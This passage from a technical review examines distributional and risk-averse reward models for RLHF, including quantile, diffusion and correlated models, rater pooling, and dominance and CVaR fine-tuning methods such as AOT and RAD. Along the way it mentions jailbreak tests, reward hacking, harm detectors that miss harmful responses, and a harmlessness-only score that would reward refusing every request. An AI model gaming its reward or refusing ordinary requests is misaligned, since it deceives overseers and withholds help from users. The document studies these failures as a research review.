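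They also tested the reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to trick a chatbot into answering harmful requests. For each jailbreak, they compared the scores of a safe response and a harmful one. The risk-averse versions ranked responses by the 0.01 quantile of the predicted scores instead of the mean.

| Reward model | Training data | Prefers the harmful response | Picks the more helpful response on harmless prompts |
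|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpful | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmless | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean-and-variance | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean-and-variance, risk-averse | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, risk-averse | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Without risk aversion, the distributional models did worse than the standard one, so the benefit comes from using the low quantile. A harmful answer to a jailbreak does well when judged for helpfulness and badly when judged for harm, so its predicted scores are widely spread and its low quantile is low. A developer who knows which instruction each annotator had could train separate models for helpfulness and harm, as Safe RLHF does, but the distributional method also works when the instructions weren't recorded. The experiment tested only how reward models rank pairs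 of responses, and did not use the reward models to train a chatbot.

### The quantile reward model

*Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF* (Dorka, 2024) starts from ratings instead of comparisons. The ratings cover 19 attributes, such as helpfulness, truthfulness and code style, each on a scale from 0 to 1. For each attribute, the model predicts 19 quantiles of the rating, from 5% to 95%. For the 5% quantile, the loss penalizes a prediction that is too high 19 times as much as one that is too low by the same amount, so the best prediction is the value that only 5% of ratings fall below.

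A second network reads the prompt and chooses a weight g for each attribute, with the weights adding up to one. The final quantiles are

Q(τ) = Σₘ gₘ Qₘ(τ)

Averaging quantiles doesn't produce a mixture of the attribute distributions, although Dorka calls it one. Suppose everyone gives a response 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, and the two attributes have equal weight. A mixture would contain equal numbers of 0s and 1s, while averaging the quantiles gives a single score of 0.5. The model's output therefore doesn't show the conflict between helpfulness and harm that distributional preference learning detected in the jailbreak test. Averaging quantiles also assumes that the people who rate a response lowest on one attribute rate it lowest on all the others.

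The spread within each attribute is also hard to interpret. Dorka mentions training on several conflicting ratings of the same response only as a future possibility. Instead, the model mostly learns how ratings vary among responses it treats as similar, and some of the ratings come from AI systems, so a wide spread may have little to do with disagreement between people.

To train a policy, Dorka replaces the average reward with the average of −exp(−λr), where r is the score and λ is positive. This exponential utility, which underlies the entropic risk measure, gives low scores more weight. Dorka trained two policies from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, one with this objective and one with the average score. The risk-averse policy scored higher at the 5% to 25% quantiles and about the same on average. But Dorka used the same reward model to train both policies and to measure these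 quantiles, so the result shows that the objective works as intended but doesn't show that people would object to fewer responses.

### Newer models

Distributional reward models have improved since, but they don't lead the field. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) extends the Bradley–Terry formula to distributions of scores, measures uncertainty by how much these distributions overlap, and subtracts a penalty for it during training. This reduced reward hacking, where a policy gets high scores for text that people wouldn't like. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) doesn't assume a shape for the distribution. Its model, DRM, starts from random noise and removes it in steps until a plausible score remains. Repeating this 32 times gives 32 sampled scores.

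Wang and colleagues' DRM averaged 66.2 over six scores from five benchmarks, compared with 64.1 for a quantile reward model and 62.3 for a single-score model that they describe as matched in data and underlying model. The best single-score model in their comparison, Skywork-Reward-V2, averaged 76.9. They trained DRM on a few hundred thousand examples and say industrial models are trained on tens of millions. More and better data therefore probably matter more for accuracy than predicting a distribution does, but the comparison doesn't show that predicting a distribution hurts.

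They also made the most direct check so far of whether the predicted spread matches human disagreement. In HelpSteer2, several people rate the same response from 0 to 4, and their helpfulness ratings differ by at least 2 for 43% of responses. DRM's distributions were on average 0.80 away from the human ones, compared with 1.03 for a baseline that predicts the same distribution for every response. For correctness, DRM beat this baseline on that measure but was slightly worse on two others. DRM's samples fell into separate groups for 63% of the responses that got both low and high helpfulness ratings, but also for 38% of those where raters almost agreed, so a split prediction is only weak evidence that the human ratings are split.

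So far, the spread has been more useful for deciding when to trust a reward model than for choosing responses. Skipping the 30% of decisions where DRM's predictions were least certain raised its accuracy on the rest by 4.6 to 7.3 percentage points on one benchmark, RMB. Ranking responses by the mean minus 0.4 standard deviations, rather than the mean alone, improved results by less than 0.4 points in every test. *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) compared models that predict the full distribution of ratings with models that predict only its variance. It favours the full distribution as more robust to noise in the data, but both kinds were about equally accurate at detecting disagreement.

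### When scores move together

Distributional preference learning also assumes that the two scores in a comparison are independent, which is a more fundamental problem. Suppose people's scores for response b have a standard deviation of 1, and everyone scores response a exactly 0.1 higher than b. Response a then wins every comparison, but the formula for independent scores predicts that it wins only 53% of the time, because the two distributions overlap almost completely. The formula in effect compares one person's score for a with a different person's score for b. To fit these comparisons, a model would have to widen the gap between the means or shrink the spread, so it would miss how much people disagree about both responses.

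Zhang and colleagues add a correlation ρ to the formula, changing the denominator to √(σ_a² + σ_b² − 2ρσ_aσ_b). The correction has to be very accurate here, since even a correlation of 0.99 gives response a only a 76% chance of winning. They estimate ρ from the share of annotators who called the pair a tie. On MultiPref, their model agreed with annotators' choices 66.4% of the time, about the same as a standard model, compared with 53.3% for the version that treats scores as independent. Their model also learned from ties and from the strength of each preference, so the correlation may explain only part of the improvement.

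Collecting more pairwise comparisons doesn't solve the problem. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) studies normally distributed scores for three or more responses, and proves that infinitely many combinations of means and correlations predict the same pairwise choices. It recommends asking people to pick the best of three responses instead. To see why this helps, suppose responses a, b and c have the same mean and spread, so each wins half of its pairwise comparisons. If their scores are independent, each is the best of the three a third of the time. But if a and b always get almost the same score, c is best half the time, and a and b are each best a quarter of the time. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2026) also argues that pairwise comparisons are not enough when people's preferences differ in unobserved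 ways.

Treating scores as independent can also hide a consistent pattern of disagreement. Suppose three equally large groups rank three responses as a, b, c; b, c, a; and c, a, b. Each response is first, second and third equally often, so all three have the same distribution of ranks, and independent draws from it would give every pair a 50% win rate. But a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, each by two to one. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) uses a cycle with these win rates to show that no single score per response can fit such data.

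Even asking people to pick the best of three responses can't show whether someone is a generous or a strict rater. Adding the same constant to all of one person's scores changes none of their choices, but it does change the distribution of scores across people. This can change the result of any rule that uses the lowest scores. Suppose Ann scores response A at 3 and response B at 1, while Ben scores A at 0 and B at 1. The lower score is 0 for A and 1 for B, so a cautious developer would choose B. If Ben adds 3 to both of his scores, the lower score becomes 3 for A and 1 for B, and the developer would choose A, even though Ben still prefers B by the same amount. Direct ratings would show the constant, but the developer would still have to judge whether Ben is happier with both responses or just gives higher numbers.

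### Pooling scores from different people

Any model that pools people's scores also assumes that their scales are comparable. If Ann prefers a by 10 points and Ben prefers b by 2, a has the higher average. But if each of Ben's points is worth ten of Ann's, b should win, and their choices, even between lotteries, would not reveal this. *DARC* (2026), a method for choosing among responses when scorers disagree, puts scorers on a common scale. For each prompt, it subtracts each scorer's average and divides by that scorer's standard deviation. This prevents one scorer from dominating just by using larger numbers. But someone who sees only a small difference in style then counts as much as someone who sees a difference between safe and dangerous advice.

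These models also assume that it doesn't matter who gives which score. Suppose an assistant answers two questions, and half of its users are satisfied with each answer. The same half might be satisfied both times, or each half might be satisfied once. A model that predicts a separate distribution for each answer makes the same predictions in both cases, even though half the users are satisfied with neither answer in the first case. It also gives a doctor's rating of medical advice the same weight as anyone else's. Equal weight is a sensible default for matters of taste, but harder to defend when some raters know more than others, or when a bad answer would harm only some of them.

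A third assumption, which decision theorists call *reduction of compound lotteries*, is that only the final probabilities of the outcomes matter, not the two stages that produce them. If a policy gives a certain response 10% of the time, and 20% of people would score that response 0, then under this assumption, this is equivalent to a 2% chance of a score of 0.

### Which stage to collapse first

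A divisive policy always gives the same response, which half of people score +1 and the other half score −1. Half the time, a mixed policy gives a response that everyone scores +1, and the rest of the time it gives one that everyone scores −1. Both policies produce equal numbers of +1 and −1 scores, so under reduction they are equally good.

A developer can pool all of a policy's scores before applying a rule, or apply the rule to each response and then average the results. For the divisive policy the order makes no difference, because it has only one response. For the mixed policy it can:

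| Rule | Divisive policy | Mixed policy, scores pooled first | Mixed policy, each response first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average of −exp(−score) | −1.54 | −1.54 | −1.54 |
| 25% quantile | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Mean minus variance | −1 | −1 | 0 |

The mean and the expected utility don't depend on the order, because both are plain averages over all the scores. The other two rules do depend on it, and when applied to each response separately, they penalise the spread between people but not the spread between responses, so they favour the mixed policy.

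The risk-averse rule of Siththaranjan and colleagues scores each response by a quantile, and Wang and colleagues subtract a multiple of each response's standard deviation. Training a policy on the average of either score would favour the mixed policy. Dorka's exponential utility gives the two policies the same value, but only if the developer averages the utilities directly. If the developer first converted each response's average utility back into an equivalent score, the divisive response would get −0.43 and the mixed policy 0.

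The table compares the rules, including the two orders where they differ. "Dominance" means respecting first-order dominance in the pooled scores, and "independence" is the axiom about mixing policies. The last column applies to Ben's added constant.

| Rule | Dominance | Independence | Reduction | Unaffected by generous raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Expected concave utility | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
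| Quantile, scores pooled first | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Quantile, each response first | No | Yes | No | No |
| Mean minus variance, scores pooled first | No | No | Yes | No |
| Mean minus variance, each response first | No | Yes | No | No |

A developer who uses quantiles or a variance penalty can therefore keep independence or reduction, but not both. Pooling the scores first breaks independence, as explained earlier for value at risk and variance penalties. Scoring each response first preserves independence, because the policy's value is then an average over its responses. With quantiles, however, this method violates dominance. If everyone raised their score for the divisive response by 0.01, the divisive policy would have higher pooled scores than the mixed policy at every quantile, but its value would be −0.99, compared with the mixed policy's 0.

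The last column shows a serious problem for models trained on comparisons. Every cautious rule in the table depends on whether raters are generous or strict, which can't be determined from comparisons. Exponential utility also depends on the arbitrary constant that such models add to all the scores for a prompt. With λ = 2, adding 3 to every score multiplies that prompt's utilities by 0.0025, so that prompt would have almost no effect on training. Dorka's ratings have a fixed scale, which avoids this second problem.

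Uncertainty can even raise a response's reward. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) asks which single reward should replace an uncertain one in the standard objective. One of its derivations treats exp(r/β) as the probability that a response is optimal and averages this over the possible rewards. The replacement reward is then β ln E[exp(r/β)], which rises with uncertainty, whereas a developer who wants to avoid reward hacking would want it to fall. With β = 1, the divisive response gets 0.43, more than a response that everyone scores 0.

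Whether the divisive policy is worse depends on what causes the spread in its scores. If people disagree, the divisive policy gives the same half of users a bad response every time, while the mixed policy treats everyone alike, so fairness is a reason to prefer the mixed policy. If the spread reflects the model's uncertainty, the response may be good for everyone or bad for everyone. A million uses would then all turn out the same way, much like a fault that makes all of a system's responses fail together, so a cautious developer should collect more ratings first. If the spread comes from one person's changing moods, the two policies are about equally good for that person over time, and there is little reason to penalize the spread.

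Scoring each response cautiously also gives no extra weight to rare harm that everyone recognises. In the running example, policy C sometimes causes severe harm and policy A never does, but if everyone agrees how harmful each response is, the scores for any one response have no spread. Taking a low quantile for each response and then averaging therefore gives both policies −1, just as average reward does. To prefer A, a developer has to take the low quantile over the scores of all the policy's responses together.

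## What happens when models are trained on dominance or tail risk?

A developer who prefers policy A, which always causes a small harm, to policy C, which rarely causes a severe one, has to train on more than the average score. Since 2024, several research groups have tried this on language models with up to 8 billion parameters. Some required one distribution of scores to dominate another, meaning it is at least as good at every quantile. Others maximised conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average score over the worst fraction α of outputs. Both approaches can improve the worst outputs as measured by the model that supplied the training signal. There is less evidence that independent judges would find the same improvement, and the training sometimes makes ordinary outputs worse.

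### Dominance between chosen and rejected responses

Melnyk and colleagues began this line of work with Alignment via Optimal Transport, or AOT. They started from direct preference optimisation (DPO), which constrains one pair of responses at a time. AOT only requires the chosen responses to do better as a group. Its unpaired version has the constraint

log [π(Y⁺ | X⁺) / π₀(Y⁺ | X⁺)]  ≽  log [π(Y⁻ | X⁻) / π₀(Y⁻ | X⁻)]

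where ≽ means first-order dominance. On the left is a random chosen response with its prompt, and on the right a random rejected response with its prompt. The prompts can differ, so a developer can use this version when each response has only a thumbs up or a thumbs down. The paired version needs both responses to every prompt. It requires the margins between them under the new policy to dominate the margins under the reference policy:

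log [π(Y⁺ | X) / π(Y⁻ | X)]  ≽  log [π₀(Y⁺ | X) / π₀(Y⁻ | X)]

Let U be the left side of either constraint and V the right side. Training minimises a penalty on the gaps between their quantiles,

∫₀¹ h(Q_U(t) − Q_V(t)) dt

where h is large for negative gaps and small for positive ones. Melnyk and colleagues got the best results with the logistic penalty, h(d) = log(1 + exp(−βd)).

With equal numbers of samples from U and V, a computer can calculate this penalty by sorting both lists and pairing their values in order, from smallest to largest. For any convex h, this pairing gives the smallest total penalty. The method's name comes from optimal transport, the mathematics of matching two distributions with the smallest total penalty.

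Suppose the data contain two prompts. On the first, the log-ratio is 1 for the chosen response and 2 for the rejected one. On the second, the values are 4 and 0. With β = 1, the penalties are:

| Matching | Gaps | Total penalty |
|---|---|---|
| By prompt, as in DPO | 1 − 2 = −1 and 4 − 0 = 4 | 1.31 + 0.02 = 1.33 |
| Sorted, as in AOT | 1 − 0 = 1 and 4 − 2 = 2 | 0.31 + 0.13 = 0.44 |

The gaps add up to 3 either way, but a convex penalty is lower when the gaps are more even. Training alternates between sorting the values to match them and adjusting the model with that matching held fixed.

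In this example, unpaired dominance holds because both sorted gaps are positive, even though training has favoured the wrong response to the first prompt. The same problem arose in the earlier comparison of pooled scores, where a better recipe hid a worse answer about a drug interaction.

Melnyk and colleagues trained several models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. On AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 compared a model's answers to 805 questions with reference answers, Merlinite-7B's score rose from 17.1% to 31.3% with unpaired AOT, 29.9% with paired AOT, 27.4% with DPO, and 24.9% with KTO, the method based on prospect theory. No method was consistently ahead on six other tests, such as school mathematics and common-sense reasoning. Larger batches raised AOT's scores, which fits the paper's theorem that the expected violation of dominance shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for n samples.

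These were strong results for models of that size in 2024, but they don't show that people would rate the policy's outputs better at every quantile. AOT orders log-ratios, which measure how much training has changed the probability of responses already in the dataset. Suppose training halves the probability of every chosen response and divides the probability of every rejected response by 100. The constraint then holds easily, but the lost probability has gone to other responses that no annotator has seen, some of which could be dangerous.

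### Dominance over a reference policy

Chittepu and colleagues apply dominance to the policy's own outputs. Their method, Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance (RAD), builds on Safe RLHF, which maximises a helpfulness reward while limiting the average of a separate harm cost. RAD replaces the limit on the average with a comparison between two distributions of costs, one from the new policy and one from the reference policy:

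maximise  E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

subject to  ∫₀¹ w(p) · max(Q₀(p) − Q(p), 0) dp ≥ κ

Here Q₀(p) and Q(p) are the cost quantiles of the reference policy and the new policy, and w(p) is the weight on each quantile. The integral adds up the new policy's reductions in cost, which must total at least κ.

The weights connect this constraint to spectral risk measures, which are weighted averages of the cost quantiles. The integral in the constraint adds up the weighted decreases in cost, and the same integral with Q₀ and Q swapped adds up the weighted increases. The first integral minus the second equals the spectral risk of the reference policy minus that of the new policy. This is the difference in average cost if the weights are equal, and the difference in CVaR if all the weight is on the worst 10% of outputs.

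The constraint requires a minimum gain but doesn't limit the loss. Suppose training lowers costs by 12 at 95% of the quantiles and raises them by 50 at the worst 5%. With equal weights, the gain is 0.95 × 12 = 11.4, which passes the threshold of 10 that Chittepu and colleagues used. The loss is 0.05 × 50 = 2.5, so the average cost falls by 8.9. The constraint would accept this policy even though the average cost of the worst 5% of outputs rises by 50, and the method is intended to control rare severe harm.

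This policy would fail if all the weight were on the worst 10%, because its gain would be only 6. But another policy could still pass despite raising CVaR by 9.2, if it lowered costs by 12 in nine-tenths of that worst 10% and raised them by 200 in the other tenth, because its weighted gain would be 10.8.

Chittepu and colleagues themselves say that the spectral risk is sure to fall by at least κ only if the loss, which they call "reverse violations", disappears. They write that in practice the loss typically approaches zero as training converges. A developer can check this with the same samples used to measure the gain, but the check will miss harm too rare to appear in them. Limiting the loss directly would be safer. Dominance means a loss of zero, but the reference policy already meets that standard, so a developer who wants improvement also needs the condition on the gain.

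### How RAD updates the policy

At each step, the algorithm generates responses, scores their costs and calculates the quantiles. It then adjusts the policy to favour responses with a high value of

r̃(x, y) + λ Σᵢ wᵢ gᵢ · 1[c(x, y) ≤ qᵢ]

The first term is the helpfulness reward minus the penalty for moving away from the reference policy. The sum is a bonus for low cost. A response gets part of this bonus for each quantile qᵢ that its cost doesn't exceed, and gᵢ is the rate at which the gain grows as that quantile falls. The multiplier λ rises while the policy is short of the threshold and falls once the policy has passed it. The researchers also smooth the matching of quantiles slightly so that gᵢ changes gradually.

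Without this smoothing, gᵢ is the same positive number wherever the new policy has a lower cost than the reference policy, and zero wherever its cost is higher. In the example with equal weights, a very safe response gets a bonus of nearly 0.95λ, while a response in the worst 5% gets none, whether its cost is 60 or 6,000. The update therefore discourages both bad responses equally relative to safe ones.

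The formula also omits the density of costs. The exact derivative of a quantile divides by the density at that quantile, which is low where costs are spread out. Chittepu and colleagues drop this term because the density is unknown, following earlier work on quantile constraints. If costs follow a bell curve, the density at the 99% quantile is about a fifteenth of the density at the median, so the exact formula would give the 99% quantile about 15 times as much influence, relative to the median, as the approximation does. In practice, RAD probably emphasizes the tail less than its weights suggest.

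### Is RAD safer than limiting average cost?

Chittepu and colleagues first fine-tuned the 3-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-3B to follow instructions. They trained the reward and cost models on BeaverTails, a dataset with separate judgements of helpfulness and harmfulness. The average cost of the reference policy was about zero, so they set Safe RLHF's limit at −10 to match RAD's required gain of 10. They trained RAD with seven sets of weights and repeated each run with three random seeds.

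In the table, "linear" weights correspond to the average cost of the worse of two random responses, and "power" weights to the average cost of the worst of three. "Exponential" gives the worst output about 20 times the weight of the best. "Wang" is a formula from insurance pricing that also emphasises the tail. The CVaR version covers the worst 10% of outputs, and the value-at-risk version focuses on costs around the 90% quantile. The last three columns compare each version with Safe RLHF on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests not used in training.

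| Method | Share of safe responses | Less harmful than Safe RLHF | Tie | More harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | 0.93 ± 0.00 | – | – | – |
| RAD, equal weights | 0.92 ± 0.05 | 38.0% | 22.2% | 39.8% |
| RAD, value at risk | 0.88 ± 0.10 | 39.6% | 28.6% | 31.8% |
| RAD, CVaR | 0.97 ± 0.00 | 28.6% | 46.5% | 24.9% |
| RAD, linear | 0.94 ± 0.03 | 34.2% | 37.0% | 28.9% |
| RAD, Wang | 0.96 ± 0.00 | 24.7% | 49.7% | 25.5% |
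| RAD, power | 0.96 ± 0.01 | 30.4% | 48.9% | 20.7% |
| RAD, exponential | 0.96 ± 0.01 | 28.0% | 52.2% | 19.9% |

The reference policy gave safe responses 55% of the time, and every method made it much safer. The CVaR version gave unsafe responses 3% of the time, compared with 7% for Safe RLHF. The version with equal weights did no better than Safe RLHF, which makes sense because with equal weights and no loss, the constraint only limits average cost. The benefit therefore seems to come from weighting the tail rather than from dominance itself.

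The safe shares come from the same cost model that supplied the training signal, so they partly measure how well each method optimised that model. The HarmBench results are more informative because GPT-4o-mini, which judged the responses, had no role in training. The power and exponential versions had clear leads of 8 to 10 points. The CVaR version led by only 3.7 points, and its shares of wins and losses varied between seeds by about 7 points. The two judges gave conflicting results for the value-at-risk version, which did worst under the cost model but was ahead on HarmBench. The HarmBench comparison also records only which of two responses is less harmful, not by how much, so it can't show whether the most severe harms became rarer.

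The CVaR version had a clearly lower average cost than Safe RLHF over its worst 10% of outputs, but a higher average cost overall, with about 92% of Safe RLHF's reduction. The reward model rated responses from the CVaR, value-at-risk and linear versions as less helpful than Safe RLHF's more often than not. The other four versions were about as helpful as Safe RLHF. These ratings again came from the same model that had supplied the training signal.

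RAD and Safe RLHF also use different training algorithms, so some of the difference in their results could come from the algorithm instead of the constraint. RAD estimates how good a response is by comparing it with a second response to the same prompt, while Safe RLHF trains an extra network to do this. Training with RAD's algorithm and Safe RLHF's limit on average cost would separate the two effects.

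### Training on the worst responses

A simpler approach is to skip the comparison with a reference distribution and maximise CVaR directly. Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, adapted this idea from research on cautious reinforcement learning. If R is the reward of a random response and q is the reward that a fraction α of responses fall at or below, the objective is

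maximise  E[R | R ≤ q]

To estimate the direction of improvement, the algorithm takes a batch of B responses and uses only the worst fraction α. Leaving out a correction for how the batch was sampled, the estimate is

(1 / αB) Σ (Rᵢ − q) ∇ log π(yᵢ | xᵢ),  summed over responses with Rᵢ ≤ q

The gradient ∇ log π(yᵢ | xᵢ) is the change in the model's parameters that makes response yᵢ more likely. Since Rᵢ − q is never positive, each update makes the worst responses less likely, in proportion to how far their rewards fall below q. But these updates don't indicate what a good response would be. If every response generated for a toxic prompt is bad, the model learns only to avoid those responses.

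Chaudhary and colleagues deal with this in two ways. They start from a model they have already fine-tuned on positive, non-toxic text, so good responses are common from the beginning. They also train on the whole batch at first, then gradually narrow it to the worst responses. Each batch has to include enough difficult prompts for the model to keep training on them.

The experiments used GPT-2 and GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. The models had to continue film reviews in a positive tone and online comments without toxicity. With GPT-2, the cautious model scored higher on both tasks than one trained on average reward, and its lead was largest on the most negative or toxic prompts.

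The examples also show how the sentiment score can mislead. One review calls a film awful and its plot stupid, then breaks off after "The acting". The model trained on average reward produced a continuation that scored −1.50. The cautious model continued with "was fantastic and I loved" and scored 0.69. That continuation is a success by the measure used in training, but it makes the review contradict itself. This is partly due to the task, which rewards a positive ending to a negative review, but the score also doesn't measure whether the change of tone makes sense.

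### One model with adjustable caution

Training for one level of α fixes how cautious the model is. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, instead train a single model that takes α as an input, so a developer can change it after training. Their objective averages over prompts and over a range of α:

maximise  E_α E_x [ CVaR_α(G) ]

Here G is the reward of a response minus the usual penalty for moving away from the reference policy.

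They calculate CVaR without sorting the responses, using the earlier formula based on averages. For rewards, CVaR is the maximum over η of

η − E[max(η − G, 0)] / α

A small network predicts the threshold η for each prompt and each α. If more than a fraction α of responses fall below the threshold, training lowers it, and if fewer do, training raises it. The policy then learns from responses with the value

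η − max(η − G, 0) / α

together with a correction for the penalty term. All responses above the threshold have the same value, η. At α = 10%, an excellent response therefore gets no more credit than a mediocre one, as long as both are outside the worst 10%. This is one reason why cautious training can make ordinary responses worse.

To make the model respond to α, Liu and colleagues add five small sets of adjustments to its attention layers, which combine information from different parts of the text. A small network mixes these sets in proportions that depend on α. This adds about 1% to the 70 million parameters of Pythia-70M.

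They trained with α at 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%, and tested at levels in between. For each test prompt, they sampled 64 responses and averaged the scores of the worst fraction. The table shows the results for Pythia-70M, and higher scores are better. The harmlessness score is the negative of the cost given by a model that detects harm. The positivity score is the probability that a film review is positive, and the toxicity score is the negative of the probability that a text is toxic.

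| Task and responses measured | Before training | Trained on worst 10% | Trained on worst 90% | Adjustable model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness, worst 20% | −2.83 | 8.48 | 5.57 | 8.54 |
| Harmlessness, worst 80% | −2.38 | 9.14 | 8.74 | 9.19 |
| Positivity, worst 20% | 0.52 | 0.66 | 0.29 | 0.67 |
| Positivity, worst 80% | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Toxicity, worst 20% | −0.460 | −0.105 | −0.292 | −0.105 |
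| Toxicity, worst 80% | −0.400 | −0.086 | −0.094 | −0.083 |

The third and fourth columns use Chaudhary and colleagues' method. Training on the worst 90% is close to training on the average, and it helped the tail much less than training on the worst 10% did on all three tasks. On film reviews, it left the worst 20% less positive than before training, although the results varied widely between the five random seeds. Training on the worst 10% had a drawback on film reviews, where the average over the worst 80% was 0.79 instead of 0.89. It had no such drawback on harmlessness or toxicity.

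The adjustable model matched or slightly beat the better of the two fixed models in every row. Liu and colleagues also found that raising its input, α, from 16% to 46% lowered the harmlessness score of the worst 20% of responses from 8.55 to 6.12, as intended. An untrained model with the desired level of caution described in its prompt scored only 0.98 at α = 20%.

A separate judge partly confirmed these results. Gemma 4, an open-weight model with 31 billion parameters, rated the safety of responses from 0 to 10. In the harmlessness task, a model trained by the older method for the tested level of α beat the adjustable model in 52–56% of comparisons. The best of the five fixed models won only 42–47% against it. The adjustable model therefore seems slightly less safe than separate models trained for each level.

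The harmlessness results are less informative about helpfulness, because the reward is only the negative of the cost. A model that refused every request would probably do well. The scores also hardly depend on the model's size. On the worst 20% of responses, the adjustable method raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score from −2.70 to 8.68 and Pythia-70M's from −2.83 to 8.54, although the Llama model has more than a hundred times as many parameters. It is hard to believe that these models were equally useful, so the score must leave out much of what users care about.

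The examples show small differences in behaviour. When asked how to make poison to kill a boss, the adjustable version of Pythia-2.8B refused at every setting. At α = 20%, it strongly advised against the idea and suggested talking to the boss. At α = 80%, its answer was worse because it added that making a lethal poison should be done under the supervision of a licensed professional, but it still gave no instructions.

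### Which tail does training improve?

Liu and colleagues calculate CVaR separately for each prompt and then average over prompts. Chaudhary and colleagues take the worst responses in a batch that mixes many prompts. These objectives can rank policies differently.

The two medical assistants described earlier, one with all its failures on a few prompts and the other with failures spread over every prompt, show how. Suppose dangerous advice causes a harm of 100 and α is 10%:

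| Assistant | CVaR over all responses | CVaR for each prompt, then averaged |
|---|---|---|
| Always fails on 1% of prompts | 10 | 1 |
| Fails 1% of the time on every prompt | 10 | 10 |

The per-prompt objective gives no extra weight to prompts on which the model always fails. It helps make answers to the same question more consistent, but a developer who wants to find and fix the most dangerous topics should pool responses across prompts. With pooling, though, a few prompts that the model can't learn to answer well can fill the whole tail. Training then keeps targeting those prompts and does not correct bad answers elsewhere.

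Developers also have to choose α. Liu and colleagues say that no field has a generally accepted procedure for this, and that researchers in energy planning, for example, often try values from 10% down to 1%. An adjustable model only postpones this choice, and it creates a new risk because someone could raise α to make the model less careful. For medical, legal and emergency uses, Liu and colleagues recommend limiting users to a tested range and recording the settings.

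The tested range matters because the theoretical guarantee weakens quickly for smaller tails. Liu and colleagues prove that the model's shortfall at an untested α is at most its shortfall at the trained levels plus a term that grows with the gaps between those levels and is inversely proportional to the smallest α. With the same gaps, lowering the smallest α from 10% to 0.1% makes this term 100 times as large, and severe harms from released models can be much rarer than 0.1%.

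### When "risk" means drift from the reference policy

*Risk-aware Direct Preference Optimization under Nested Risk Measure* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses the same mathematics to try to prevent a model from losing abilities during training. Risk here means the possibility that the new policy moves too far from the reference policy, not that it harms someone.

Their method modifies DPO. Let u be the usual DPO margin between the chosen response y⁺ and the rejected response y⁻. The new loss is

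−log s( u − kβ [D(y⁻) − D(y⁺)] )

where s is the logistic function, k sets the strength of the extra term, and D measures drift along a response. At each token, the method compares the probabilities that the reference policy and the new policy give to the possible next tokens, using log(π₀ / π). An earlier method averages this quantity at each step, which gives the KL divergence, and adds up the results. Zhang and colleagues replace the average with CVaR or the entropic risk measure, so D depends on more than the average change. In the more stable of their two versions, training treats the drift along the chosen response as a fixed baseline and changes only the drift along the rejected one.

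They tested the method on GPT-2 Large with film reviews, and on two Pythia models with Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless conversations. It usually ranked pairs of responses at least as accurately as the earlier method while drifting less. On AlpacaEval, after correcting for answer length, the stable version won 55.7% of comparisons, compared with 52.2% for the corresponding earlier version and 44.7% for DPO. The paper describes the opponent in one place as a version of GPT-4 and in another as an open model with 12 billion parameters. The open model is much more plausible, given how small the tested models are.

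Reducing drift doesn't necessarily reduce harm. If the reference policy gives dangerous advice in 1% of its responses, a policy with no drift gives it just as often, and removing that advice counts as drift. The method is therefore no substitute for training on a harm score, but it could complement such training because reward models are usually least accurate on responses unlike those they were trained on.

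### Learning from few samples

Training on the tail discards most of the data. If α is 10%, only about a tenth of the responses determine each update. If the contributions of tail responses vary about as much as those of other responses, the update is roughly three times as noisy as one based on the whole batch. Matching the whole batch's precision would take about ten times as many responses.

For each update, Liu and colleagues used 8 prompts with 32 responses each, so the worst 10% contained about three responses per prompt. At α = 1%, the model would learn from at most the single worst response to most prompts. RAD generates only two responses per prompt, so it pools responses from all its processors before calculating quantiles.

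The problem gets worse as the model improves. If 1% of responses are harmful, a batch of 256 contains between two and three harmful responses on average, and about 8% of batches contain none. If the rate falls to one in a million, the whole training run of 10,000 updates, or 2.56 million responses, would contain only two or three harmful responses on average. In nearly every batch, the "worst 10%" would then be harmless responses that happened to score slightly lower than the rest. Training would keep changing the style of these responses while doing almost nothing to reduce the remaining harm.

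Generating more responses from difficult prompts helps, as does importance sampling from a riskier model. Both methods depend on knowing roughly where harmful responses occur, because a developer who has never seen a certain kind of failure can't easily make it more common in training.

### Depending on the reward model's extremes

More samples don't correct wrong scores, and choosing the lowest scores also selects the reward model's mistakes. Suppose 1% of responses are harmful, and a harm detector gives very low scores to 90% of these but also to 5% of harmless responses. The detector flags 5.85% of all responses, and about 85% of those are harmless. Training on the worst 5% or so would mostly teach the model to avoid acceptable answers, such as an explanation of which medicines are poisonous to children. These errors would also affect training on the average, but the other 94% of responses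 would still influence the result.

The harmful responses that the detector misses are a more serious problem. They don't appear in the tail, so cautious training gives them no extra weight. If training removed every response that the detector flags, the measured rate of harm would be zero, but the true rate would still be about 0.1%, all of it from responses the detector can't recognise.

The size of extreme scores is also hard to learn from comparisons. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a response whose cost is 10 points higher than another's is judged more harmful in 99.995% of comparisons. For a 20-point difference, the figure is 99.9999998%. No realistic dataset could distinguish these two cases, especially if annotators sometimes make careless mistakes. Yet CVaR averages these scores, so doubling a poorly measured cost can change which policy looks safer.

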